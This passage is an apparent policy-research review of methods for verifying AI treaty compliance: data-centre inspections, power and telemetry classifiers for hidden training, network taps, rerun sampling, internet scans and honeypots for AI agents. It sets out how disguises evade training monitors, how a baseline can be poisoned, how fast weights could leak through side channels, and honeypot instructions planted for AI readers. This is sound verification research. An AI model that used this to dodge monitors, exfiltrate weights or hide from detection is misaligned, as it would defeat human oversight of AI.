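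AI projects can also be much faster than nuclear ones. Even Fordow, a success for Western intelligence, was under construction for years before it was publicly announced. A state that already had the chips could finish a training run within months. Because lawful data centres are far more common than enrichment plants, a tip about a suspicious building is also more likely to lead to a lawful site.

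### What inspectors could check

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, made at the demand of another party to an agreement. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such visits, and five include protection for whistleblowers.

Besides checking serial numbers, inspectors could install cameras to detect whether anyone later removes chips. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could look for unmetered generators and hidden power cables. They could also visit during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites, to check that the building has no secret rooms. It is much harder to find out what the chips have been computing.

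Inspectors can check a random sample of racks instead of opening every one. If someone has tampered with 5% of the racks in a large data centre, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those racks. If they have tampered with only 0.1%, the chance is about 6%.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, physical inspections are possible today but take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a scale of AI audits whose highest level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous checks for deception. The researchers who devised the scale say this level is not yet feasible.

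### Why notice matters

The draft treaty would require access within 24 hours, which is probably soon enough to find a large cluster. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which weigh about 160 tonnes and would be difficult to remove overnight without anyone noticing. But the treaty would also require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Three servers exceed that limit, and a van could take them away in an afternoon. Software evidence can disappear within minutes if an operator stops a program and deletes its logs.

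In June 1991, guards kept inspectors out of a site near Fallujah, Iraq, while trucks carrying enrichment equipment left by another exit. The inspectors photographed the trucks, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The photographs became strong evidence because the equipment was too large to hide quickly.

Existing treaties give hosts different amounts of time before inspectors enter a site. IAEA inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice for visits under the agency's Additional Protocol, which widens their access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host country has up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive to let them into a suspected site, but the inspectors may watch vehicles leaving in the meantime. At a data centre, watching vehicles would help inspectors detect the removal of servers, but not the deletion of files.

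### Why hosts refuse

A government may refuse an inspection even when it has broken no rules. Inspectors could see trade secrets, customers' data or military work, and some of them may be spies. US officials acknowledged in 1999 that American agents had worked under cover in UN inspection teams in Iraq. Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control for years, including in the 1963 dispute over how many inspections a nuclear test ban should allow.

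*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes narrower inspections to make them more acceptable. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and might check only whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment on randomly chosen racks. Such inspections would protect more secrets but would not help find an undeclared site. The paper treats inspections as a long-term goal, noting that the IAEA took 13 years from its founding to agree its model inspection rules.

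The main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical, according to *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026). But political positions can change, as when the Soviet Union eventually accepted very intrusive inspections under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles.

The draft AI treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year, so inspecting 1,000 buildings flagged by a search would take at least 50 years. Its executive council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites unless the final text made an exception. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. However, no member requested a challenge inspection in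 the convention's first 25 years.

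## Checking what a known data centre is running

An inspector inside a declared data centre can count the chips, but a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. To find an undeclared workload, the inspector needs evidence of what the chips have been computing. The table lists four ways to get that evidence, and a fifth method for detecting cloud customers who split one large job across several accounts.

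| Method | Who measures | What the inspector learns | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for chip-hours | The operator, or in future a secure module on each chip | How many chips each job used, and for how long | Operators have logs; tamper-proof accounting is an early design |
| Classifying workloads | A cloud provider reading its own chips, or an inspector with a power sensor | Whether a chip seems to be training a model, running one or doing something else | Prototypes work on real chips; for whole buildings there are only simulations |
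| Recording network traffic | Devices that both sides have examined | Fingerprints of the data, or samples of it | Ordinary network taps are on sale; the treaty versions exist on paper |
| Rerunning declared work | A computer that the inspector trusts | Whether a recorded result matches the declared job | On paper |
| Adding up split jobs | Cloud providers and a regulator | Which jobs might together form one large training run | On paper, though providers already collect most of the data |

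### Accounting for every chip-hour

A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares what each chip was doing in each of those hours, and the inspector checks that the declared jobs and idle time add up to the total. The software that assigns chips to jobs already produces most of this information. The declaration shows the inspector the size and timing of every job, which a competitor would like to know, but it does not show the model or the data.

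A false log can still account for every chip-hour. For example, the operator might assign all 10,000 chips to a chatbot that needs only 6,000. To notice the problem, the inspector has to know how much work the chatbot did and how many chip-hours that work requires. If tests show that one chip-hour is enough for 1,000 answers, and the chatbot gave 4.32 billion answers in a 30-day month, it needed 4.32 million chip-hours. The operator logged 7.2 million, so the other 2.88 million need an explanation.

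Such estimates are never exact, because demand varies and chips break down, and a margin of error that is harmless at a small site can be too large at a bigger one. If the operator can pass off 5% of its chip-hours as ordinary inefficiency, it can hide 500 chips at this site. Those H100s, running at 40% of their top speed, would need almost 16 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the former US reporting threshold. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the same 5% is 5,000 chips, which would reach the threshold in about 19 months.

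Electricity use gives an independent check on total computation, though *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found it weak by itself. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, notes that an inspector who can rerun the declared work can set a much tighter limit on how much computation could be hidden. A secure module on the chip could also record the computation, so that the inspector would not have to trust the operator's logs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one such proposal, FlexHEG, which is still at an early design stage and is meant to prove even that certain operations did not take place.

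### Telling training from inference

A model needs only a forward pass to answer a question, in which the data goes through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's numbers should change, and then an update that changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a piece of text therefore uses about three times as much energy as just processing it.

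The difference between training and inference also shows in the power use of groups of servers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure Planning* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the power capacity unused, because many chips reached their peak power draw at the same time, while inference left about 21% unused.

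Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a classifier to recognise AI training. It correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second windows. On types of chip that were not in its training data, it was at least 99.8% accurate.

They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier on them. Before any retraining, the classifier caught between 6% and 96% of the first round's disguised runs, depending on the disguise. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had been trained on. New disguises still got past it, especially in the last round, when the person disguising the job knew how the classifier worked. Some of those disguises got past the existing version 94% of the time. A version retrained on similar disguises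 caught 43% to 87% of runs under a disguise it had not been trained on.

Disguises that spread training over several chips did much worse. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of them, partly because training creates distinctive traffic between chips. For a rule on large models, this result matters more than the failures on single chips, because a run above the threshold needs thousands of chips, although the largest machines in the experiment had only eight.

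False alarms are a bigger obstacle than you would expect from the headline accuracy. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of windows in which no training took place. Each chip has 2,880 windows a day, so 10,000 chips running only inference would produce about 880,000 false flags a day. Combining many windows would remove random errors, but it would not help with a lawful job that resembles training, because that job would look just as much like training an hour later.

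The method also works only if the readings are genuine. A cloud provider checking a customer can usually trust them, because the customer doesn't control the underlying machine. These checks are the closest to practical use. An operator who owns the chips, however, could report invented readings or replay old ones, so a treaty would need chips that protect and sign their readings.

### Measuring power from outside the chip

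An inspector can avoid relying on the operator's software by attaching a sensor to the power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this on one Nvidia H200. They took 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of workload, measuring the current 10 million times a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. The clearest sign of training was the update at the end of each step, when the chip draws less power because it is mostly moving data.

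They made another 680 recordings with four disguises. For each disguise, the table compares a classifier trained only on undisguised work with one also trained on the other three disguises.

| Type of disguise | Detection rate without practice on disguises | Detection rate after practice on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94–100% | 100% |
| Breaking up the update | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the job down | 74–92% | 100% |
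| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing inference with training of a small add-on to the model | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an extra test for the update | 90–100% | 98–100% |

Disguise also reduced the operator's training speed by 28% to 69%. The disguise that was hardest to detect trained only a small add-on, which limits how the model can change compared with training all of it. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the extra test after finding that weakness in detection, so an operator who knew about the test might find another.

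These classifiers can also behave unpredictably on unfamiliar workloads. Kimpson applied two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published to new recordings from the same model of chip. The version trained on disguised workloads caught all three runs in which training secretly shared the chip with inference, but it also mislabelled as training every window in which the chip was processing customers' prompts. The version without that preparation made this mistake in only 2.4% of windows, but missed one of the three hidden runs completely.

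An operator might also object that the sensor could reveal details of its models. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's structure, and even its weights, from physical signals. Their classifier lost little accuracy when they discarded 255 of every 256 measurements, so an inspector could probably use a much slower sensor.

One meter for a whole building would be simpler to install and guard than thousands of sensors. During a large training run, the chips pause together about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, it detected training in at least 96% of five-minute windows, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The detection rate of a conventional test for a fixed rhythm fell from 98% to 23%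 when the rhythm drifted moderately.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false alarm rate per window means about three false alarms a day at every honest operator's site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore add up the evidence from successive windows, which cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 0.1% over a whole day.

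Only one of the eight disguises, large variations in the amount of work per step, seriously weakened the method. The strongest version hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of such runs over a full day. Watching for longer would not catch most of the others, because the evidence did not build up over time in 25 of the 200 simulated runs. In an experiment with a very small model, this disguise required 93% more compute to train the model equally well, which a state might accept if it cared more about secrecy than efficiency.

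All of the power data came from a model of a data centre, because measurements from real ones are proprietary. Some lawful work, such as processing a large batch of documents, also draws power in a regular rhythm. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, and an operator might install them anyway to protect the grid. The inspector would then need a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

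### Checking for anything undeclared

The methods above look for signs of training. Kimpson instead recorded the power signature of the permitted work on one H200, then flagged any activity on the chip that did not match it. This way, an inspector does not have to predict every disguise, and a cheating operator has to imitate the permitted work, not just avoid looking like training.

The permitted work was idling, reading prompts and generating text with a small model of 168 million parameters. The method learned only from recordings of that work, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, even under five types of disguise. Kimpson also hid 188 bursts of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in a day of inference. The monitor detected them all, with a median delay of 3 seconds, though in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the burst began.

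The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and generated text for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms during text generation, though so short a test can't rule out a rate of six an hour on each chip, which would be unmanageable at a large site.

The recordings of permitted work are the weak point, because the inspector makes them on a chip that the operator controls. If the recordings leave out a lawful job, the monitor sounds an alarm almost the whole time that job runs, which is inconvenient but easy to notice. It is worse if the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording, because the monitor can then accept training as normal. In one test, training in 18 of the 340 windows used to set the alarm level was enough to make one hidden run undetectable, and the monitor gave no sign that it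 had stopped working.

Kimpson concludes that inspectors must witness the recording and later test the monitor with work they know to be training. In the example just given, a test using only ordinary training would have given false reassurance, because the monitor still caught more than 99% of it and missed only the disguised run. Inspectors should also spread the recordings over several days. When Kimpson used only four minutes from one day, the method flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

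An alarm means that the work was undeclared, whether or not it was AI training. The alarm was on almost continuously while the chip ran ordinary non-AI programs. The approach therefore suits a site that runs a few declared workloads better than a cloud data centre with thousands of changing jobs. Kimpson did not test it with a long list of permitted work.

This advantage may matter more if training and inference become harder to tell apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that their signatures may become more similar as AI systems change. It also notes that developers can now make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, which a search for training would not detect.

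### Recording traffic between machines

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap on every link between a data centre and the outside world. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a piece of data, and any change to the data would almost certainly change the number. The inspector can hold the fingerprints while the operator keeps the data. If the inspector later asks to check an exchange, the operator has to produce data that match the fingerprint, so it cannot rewrite its records.

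The design has to capture all traffic, add very little delay and stop the operator from hiding much information inside ordinary messages. It focuses on services such as chatbots, and an acknowledged drawback is that it could make them work less well for customers.

A tap at the edge of the site would also miss a training run that uses data already inside and sends nothing out. Baker and colleagues describe taps between servers or racks, which would log random samples of the data going into and out of the AI chips. Analysts would check whether the samples fit the programs the operator declared. The samples could contain trade secrets or customers' messages, so they would have to be analysed where neither side could copy them. Both sides would also need to examine the taps, since the operator might worry about spying and the inspector about tampering. Baker and colleagues think tapping the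 links between a chip and its memory would be very difficult.

Taps that can also send data into a cluster would allow another check. The inspector could require most of the cluster's memory to hold random data or a declared model, which would leave little room for a secret model, and then ask for parts of the contents back to check that they are there.

The pattern of traffic is less informative than its content. Scher and Thiergart rate monitoring the traffic within a server as a moderately feasible way to classify its work, but note that this may not distinguish training from inference, since both can split a model across chips. A more forceful option is to allow traffic in only one direction. If one group of chips holds a model's early layers and another holds the later ones, inference only needs to send data forwards, while training also sends corrections back. Equipment that blocked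 the return path would interfere with training, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to need a custom design and do not know how easily an operator could get around it.

### How much leakage is tolerable

An operator could try to send data around the taps. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists routes such as radio signals, power cables and vibration. It suggests that an inspector should not try to stop every leak, because a leak of a few kilobits a second is too slow for most of what a cheating operator would want to do.

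The calculation is simple. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, contains 560 billion bits:

560,000,000,000 bits ÷ 5,000 bits per second = 112,000,000 seconds, or about three and a half years.

Copying the model out at that speed would be pointless. Training across two sites would be pointless too, because the sites would have to exchange updates of a similar size repeatedly.

A 100-megabyte add-on to a model is much smaller, and at 5 kilobits a second it would leave the site in under two days. The same channel can carry about 600 characters of text a second, so the written answers of a hidden model already running inside could easily get out. MIRI calls such channels "borderline useless" for secretly running a model across several places, especially if inspectors regularly wipe the memory. The wiping is probably essential, because limiting how fast data can leave doesn't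 stop a hidden model from running in one place.

Keeping the leak that small would also take work. MIRI cites an experiment in which ordinary memory chips transmitted 300 kilobits a second by radio at very close range, fast enough to send the 70-billion-parameter model in about three weeks. Sound sent through 6 centimetres of steel reached 17 megabits a second, which would send the model in nine hours. MIRI's proposed defences include metal enclosures, jammers, sensors and unannounced inspections, and the parts are estimated to cost less than 1% of the cluster's price. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has tried to defeat the complete system.

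### Rerunning a random sample

Records show what the operator claims to have computed. To test a claim, the inspector can run the same program with the same model and input on a trusted computer, then compare the result with the operator's. Rerunning everything would take about as much computing as the original work, so Baker and colleagues propose rerunning only part of the work.

If a share *f* of the records is false and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

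1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| Records checked | 1% are false | 0.1% are false | 0.01% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% |

For a 95% chance, the inspector needs about 3 ÷ *f* checks. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 3,000 checks are about as informative at a site with a billion records as at one with a million. An inspector who reruns 100 records a day would reach 3,000 checks in a month.

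The formula assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record. If reruns expose false records only half the time, the inspector needs twice as many checks. The formula also treats all records alike, although one might describe a single answer and another a week's work by 1,000 chips. The inspector should therefore choose chip-hours at random instead of records, so that a job's chance of selection depends on how much computing it used.

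The records must also be complete, which is a harder condition to meet. If the operator leaves a secret job out of the records, every record in the sample can still be true. Rerunning recorded jobs therefore depends on chip-hour accounts or network taps to show that no work is missing, and it cannot reveal anything about an undeclared site.

The sample must also be unpredictable. An operator that knew which records the inspector would choose could make sure those were correct. The operator should therefore hand over fingerprints of all its records before the inspector draws the sample, and should not be able to influence the draw.

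The inspector does not need to see the data during a rerun. A computer in a sealed room at the site could compare the results and report only whether they match. But both governments would have to trust that computer, and landmark servers for locating chips have the same problem. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a result is correct without revealing the data, but for large models they still take far more computing than the original work.

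### Telling faults from cheating

A mismatch does not prove that the operator lied. Chips occasionally make errors, and a correct program can give slightly different results on different runs. Computers round off decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on how many customers' requests the chip was handling at once. In a language model, a tiny difference may change one word and, as a result, the rest of the answer.

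The operator can prevent many of these mismatches by recording the software version and which requests the chip processed together. The inspector could also accept small differences, but the operator might then use those differences to hide information in the results.

Even rare faults can make cheating hard to detect. Suppose that one in 1,000 honest records fails to match. An inspector who checks 3,000 records will find about three mismatches at an honest site, and about six at a site where another one in 1,000 records is false. But an honest site would produce six or more about 8% of the time, so six mismatches are only a reason to look further. With 30,000 checks, the inspector would expect about 30 mismatches at the honest site and 60 at the other, and an honest site would almost never produce 60 by chance.

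This works only if the inspector knows the normal fault rate, which the two sides would have to measure together beforehand. The pattern of mismatches also helps distinguish faults from cheating, because random faults should be scattered or come from a chip that engineers can remove and test. If mismatches recur in one customer's jobs or at the same time of night, cheating is a more likely explanation. A second rerun on another machine would show whether the inspector's own equipment was at fault.

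Kimpson compares an alarm from a power monitor to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection: it starts an investigation but does not alone establish a violation. The same approach makes sense for a failed rerun. The parties would need to agree in advance how the investigation proceeds and ends, because otherwise a cheating operator could blame every mismatch on faulty hardware.

### Jobs split across cloud accounts

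A developer that rents its chips can avoid a compute threshold by dividing a large training run into smaller jobs. It might run them one after another, each continuing from the last, or all at the same time, regularly combining the results. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a bank deposit to stay below the reporting limit.

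Their proposal has two steps:

- Each cloud provider marks a job as possible training if its total computation, its speed or the capacity of its network links exceeds a limit. The suggested limit for total computation is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the former US reporting threshold, so that the parts of a divided run would still count.
- The provider or a regulator then adds up a customer's marked jobs, both those that follow one another and those that run together and exchange a lot of data. If the combined computation or speed is too high, someone investigates.

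Developers could stay under the speed limit by training more slowly, so Seferis and Fist want it low enough that training a leading model would take at least three or four years, by which time the model would be out of date. A run of 10²⁶ operations over three years needs about 10¹⁸ operations a second, the top speed of roughly 1,000 H100s. Many companies rent that many chips for lawful work, and the limit would flag all of them. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in exchange for missing fewer violations, and they expect few customers to be large enough to be affected.

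The researchers did not test the method on real or simulated jobs. Their case depends on several assumptions, including that fewer than ten providers can support the largest training runs and that all of these providers check who their customers are. They report that providers already collect most of the measurements. Arrangements for sharing the measurements among providers or with a central regulator are only partly in place, and would need cooperation between countries.

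Identity checks are probably the weakest part of the method, because it adds up jobs by customer. A developer that rented through several front companies, as chip smugglers have done, would look like several smaller customers. Traffic between their jobs might reveal the connection, but only if the providers compared their records.

The method is also less useful against a government. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state can act as a single customer and break a large workload into small, innocent-looking pieces. It may also control the cloud provider, and then the provider's reports are no more independent than the state's own declaration.

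According to Seferis and Fist, training that needs almost no communication between sites could defeat the method. Researchers have already cut the traffic about 500-fold for models of up to a billion parameters, using four servers with eight H100s each. But for a much larger model, the remaining traffic would still be easy to see. A 70-billion-parameter model that sent one byte per parameter every 500 steps would send 70 gigabytes each time. If developers learned to train separate parts of a leading model almost independently and join them at the end, little traffic would be left to connect the jobs.

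## Scanning networks for AI servers, agents and unapproved tools

Searchers look at network activity to find an unapproved agent or a small model on a laptop, because chip registers and power meters are little help in finding these. Searchers can check which machines answer a request, how a visitor to a website behaves, or which online services a company's staff use.

### How an internet-wide scan works

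An internet-wide scan sends a short request, or probe, to every public internet address and records the replies. IPv4, the older of the two addressing systems in use, has about 4.3 billion possible addresses. A scanner that sends a million probes a second covers them all in about 72 minutes. Each probe specifies a port, a number that tells the receiving computer which program should handle the message, and the reply usually identifies that program.

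The best-studied target is Ollama, a free program for running AI models on one's own computer. It normally uses port 11434 and has no built-in password check. A standard installation accepts requests only from the same computer, but a common way of installing it on servers can open it to the internet. Many tutorials also tell users to change the setting so that it accepts outside requests. Anyone who finds an exposed server can run its models at the owner's expense.

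*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scanned port 11434 across all IPv4 addresses almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026. When a machine gave a valid Ollama reply, the study requested its list of models and software version but did not run any of the models.

### What the scans found

The number of addresses that answered rose from 10,473 on the first day to a peak of 16,821 in April 2025, fell to about 11,500 by July and ended the year at 16,059. Over the year, Xu and colleagues got replies from 152,137 different addresses. About a quarter of these appeared on only one day, and the median address appeared on five. A monthly scan would have a one-in-six chance of catching a server that was online for five days in a row.

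Two other studies produced much larger counts than a single day of this scan. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by the security company SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, added up results from 293 days. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) searched FOFA, an existing index of machines on the internet. The Hacker News (2026) reported China's share of the SentinelLABS total.

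| Study | Method | Ollama servers counted | Countries with the largest shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Daily scan for a year | 10,473 to 16,821 a day; 152,137 addresses in total | China 29%, United States 22%, Germany 9% |
| SentinelLABS | Repeated scans over 293 days | 175,108 in total | China just over 30% |
| Hou and colleagues | Search of an index on 20 April 2025 | 155,423 | United States 35%, China 18%, for all 15 types of software in the study |

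In April 2025, the index listed about nine times as many Ollama servers as answered the daily scan five days later, when responses peaked. The index probably still contained many servers that had gone offline, and it may have listed some machines more than once. Hou and colleagues' headline total of 320,102 "LLM services" needs similar care because it includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, a general programming tool that people often use for work unrelated to language models.

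Even the yearly totals are counts of addresses, not machines. Many home internet connections change address from time to time, so one computer can be counted several times.

It is also hard to tell who runs the servers. SentinelLABS placed 56% of them on the networks of telecoms companies, which include home internet providers, but a different grouping of the same data gave 32%. Between 16% and 19% fitted no category. An address usually identifies the network operator, and a searcher would need that operator's help to identify the customer.

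Most of the servers seem to be small. SentinelLABS found that the most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and most were compressed to four bits per parameter. With that compression, a 14-billion-parameter model takes up about 7 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card. These scans therefore provide little information about the large clusters that a treaty would regulate.

### What scans miss

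A scan finds only machines that answer a stranger, whereas signals intelligence can also intercept traffic between machines that would not. Xu and colleagues list several kinds of Ollama server that their method could not see:

- servers on private networks or behind a firewall
- servers that require a login before they reply
- servers that use a different port
- servers reachable only through IPv6, the newer addressing system.

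Searching every port would help with the third of these, but each address has 65,536 ports, so a full search of IPv4 at a million probes a second would take almost nine years. IPv6 has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses, far too many to try one by one.

The replies can also be false. Any program can return the text that an Ollama server would send, and an owner can change what a real server reports. The most common version in the year-long scan was 0.1.33, released in 2024, which has a well-known security hole. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that few owners updated their servers after installing them. That is plausible, but someone setting up a decoy to attract attackers would also choose an old version with a well-known hole, so some of the servers may be decoys.

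Scanning therefore works well for finding systems that careless owners have left exposed, but poorly for finding those hidden on purpose. A state that wanted to hide an AI cluster would have no reason to let it answer requests from the internet.

### How websites recognise AI crawlers and agents

A website has an advantage over a scanner, because the AI software has to come to it. Some of these visitors are crawlers, which copy pages to train models or answer questions. Others are agents that click, scroll and fill in forms for a user. Websites have several ways to tell them from people:

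- **Declared identity.** Each request contains a line of text naming the software that sent it. OpenAI's training crawler, for example, calls itself GPTBot. A site can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, but obeying it is voluntary, and any program can give a false name.
- **Address lists.** Websites can block addresses that belong to data centres or have a history of abuse. Some agents avoid this by sending their traffic through home internet connections.
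- **Cryptographic signatures.** An operator publishes a key, and its software signs each request so that the website can verify the sender. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a draft standard for this from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules.
- **Technical fingerprints.** A browser reveals its screen size, processor cores, encryption settings and many other details. Unusual or contradictory combinations suggest automation.
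- **Behaviour and timing.** People and agents move the mouse and type differently. The features listed in *FP-Agent* (2026) include the curvature of mouse movements and the average delay between keystrokes.

Of these methods, only signatures can prove who operates an agent, but they work only for operators that want to be recognised. An unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent whose operator is hiding it.

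### How accurate agent detection is

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents on nine websites with different defences, including robots.txt, puzzles meant to keep out machines, and free tools from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. The agent OpenClaw got past all nine with both AI models the researchers tried. Claude for Chrome, which works inside the user's own browser, did so with one of its two models.

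An agent that gets past a defence may still be recognisable. The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish the agents from each other, from older automation tools and from people.

| Evidence used | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Encryption settings | 45.4% |
| Internet address and network | 59.6% |
| Address and encryption settings | 80.6% |
| Browser details | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

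Agents that ran in the cloud were the easiest to recognise. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, signed its requests and always reported the same screen size, which no other tool in the experiment used. Agents on a user's own computer were harder to spot because they shared the user's IP address and often the same browser. "Stealth" settings sometimes made an agent more conspicuous. One such setting made the agent report an older browser than its other details indicated.

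The 99.3% figure comes from tests of only about 274 visits each, so it amounts to about two mistakes per test. Because all the human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux computers, the experiment cannot show how often the classifier would mistake an ordinary customer with an unusual browser for an agent.

Behaviour can also reveal which AI model is controlling an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls and pauses of agents running 14 different models on Wikipedia and Amazon. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false attributions. The score was 96% for the easiest model to identify and 45% for the hardest, compared with about 7% for guessing.

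Those results apply to models and software that the classifier had seen in training. When the researchers changed the software connecting the model to the browser, accuracy fell almost to chance, though training on both versions brought it back to between 74% and 81%. For models missing from the training data, the classifier was usually only modestly better than chance at identifying them as new. Random delays between actions also weakened it until the researchers retrained it on delayed recordings. The method also assumes that the website has already identified the visitor as an agent.

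### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

A public dispute in August 2025 shows how hard it can be to prove who sent undeclared traffic. On 4 August, Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) accused the AI search company Perplexity of hiding its crawlers. Cloudflare said that Perplexity first visited websites under its own name and, when blocked, appeared to return under a different name and from different networks. Cloudflare also said that Perplexity ignored robots.txt files or sometimes did not read them.

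Perplexity replied that its agents fetch pages only when a user asks for something, and only the content needed for the answer. It also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a company that rents out browsers for AI agents, and that it used BrowserBase only occasionally. The Verge Today carried this reply and reported that Cloudflare had removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and begun blocking the traffic it considered disguised.

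Cloudflare has a commercial interest here, since it sells protection against bots and had begun a month earlier to help websites charge AI crawlers. Perplexity depends on access to those websites. The two companies also disagreed about what the rules should cover. If visiting a page on behalf of a user doesn't count as crawling, some of the traffic might be acceptable even if Cloudflare identified its source correctly.

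Rented browsers make it hard to tell which AI company sent a request, because requests from several companies can come from the same addresses and look alike. A website can address this with a canary token, a unique phrase that it shows to only one visitor. If a chatbot later repeats the phrase, the page must have reached that chatbot. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) applies this idea to AI scrapers. A repeated phrase would not prove that the chatbot's owner sent the visitor, since the owner could have obtained the text from another company.

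### Decoy servers for AI attackers

Security researchers also set up decoys, or honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to. Almost every visitor is therefore an attacker, a scanner or a researcher. Identifying the AI agents among them is harder, because simple scripts constantly attack machines across the internet.

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe a decoy system they built at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. It used ten internet addresses in various countries, some with names that suggested government defence systems. The researchers hid instructions in the login message, some files and the replies to common commands. One instruction asked any AI reading it to enter a particular command before continuing its task.

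They then combined two tests:

| Visitor | Follows the hidden instruction? | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary script | No, because it cannot understand the text | Usually under 1.7 seconds |
| Person | Possibly | Several seconds or more |
| AI agent | Often | Usually under 1.7 seconds |

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 break-in attempts, and the researchers judged that eight visitors might be AI agents. That is about one possible agent per million attempts, not per million attackers, since a single script can make thousands of attempts.

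Reworr and Volkov counted any attacker that followed the hidden instruction as a potential AI agent, even if it failed the timing test. In one of the two cases the paper describes, the visitor often took more than ten seconds between commands, and they think it was probably a person. But the decoys would have missed any agent that ignored the instruction, and they covered only one method of remote login.

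These figures date from January 2025, and Palisade does not seem to have published a later total in a paper, so they are now a poor guide to how common AI attacks are. The timing test may also be out of date, because the researchers set the limit using agents based on GPT-4o, and models that reason for longer before acting may respond more slowly.

Hidden instructions are also becoming less reliable as developers train models to ignore them. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) therefore built decoys that require the attacker to reveal something to get what it wants. A fake control system might withhold a password until the visitor writes a short explanation of a software change. AI models word such texts differently, so a classifier compares the explanation with samples from known models. Some decoys also request the model's name during the connection procedure, and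 many agents give it.

The combined method identified the correct model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of cases. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still provided useful evidence. The method is designed to identify which model an AI attacker uses, not whether an attacker is an AI. The writing classifier picks the closest match among the 15 models, so it would label a person or an unfamiliar model as one of them.

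A decoy also works only if the attacker interacts with it. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI attacker recognised common decoys 97% of the time when its instructions included clues to look for, and 19% of the time without them. If an agent leaves as soon as it suspects a decoy, the defender may have too little evidence to identify the agent. An AI company can investigate its own agents more easily because it can read their logs.

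### How organisations look for unapproved AI use

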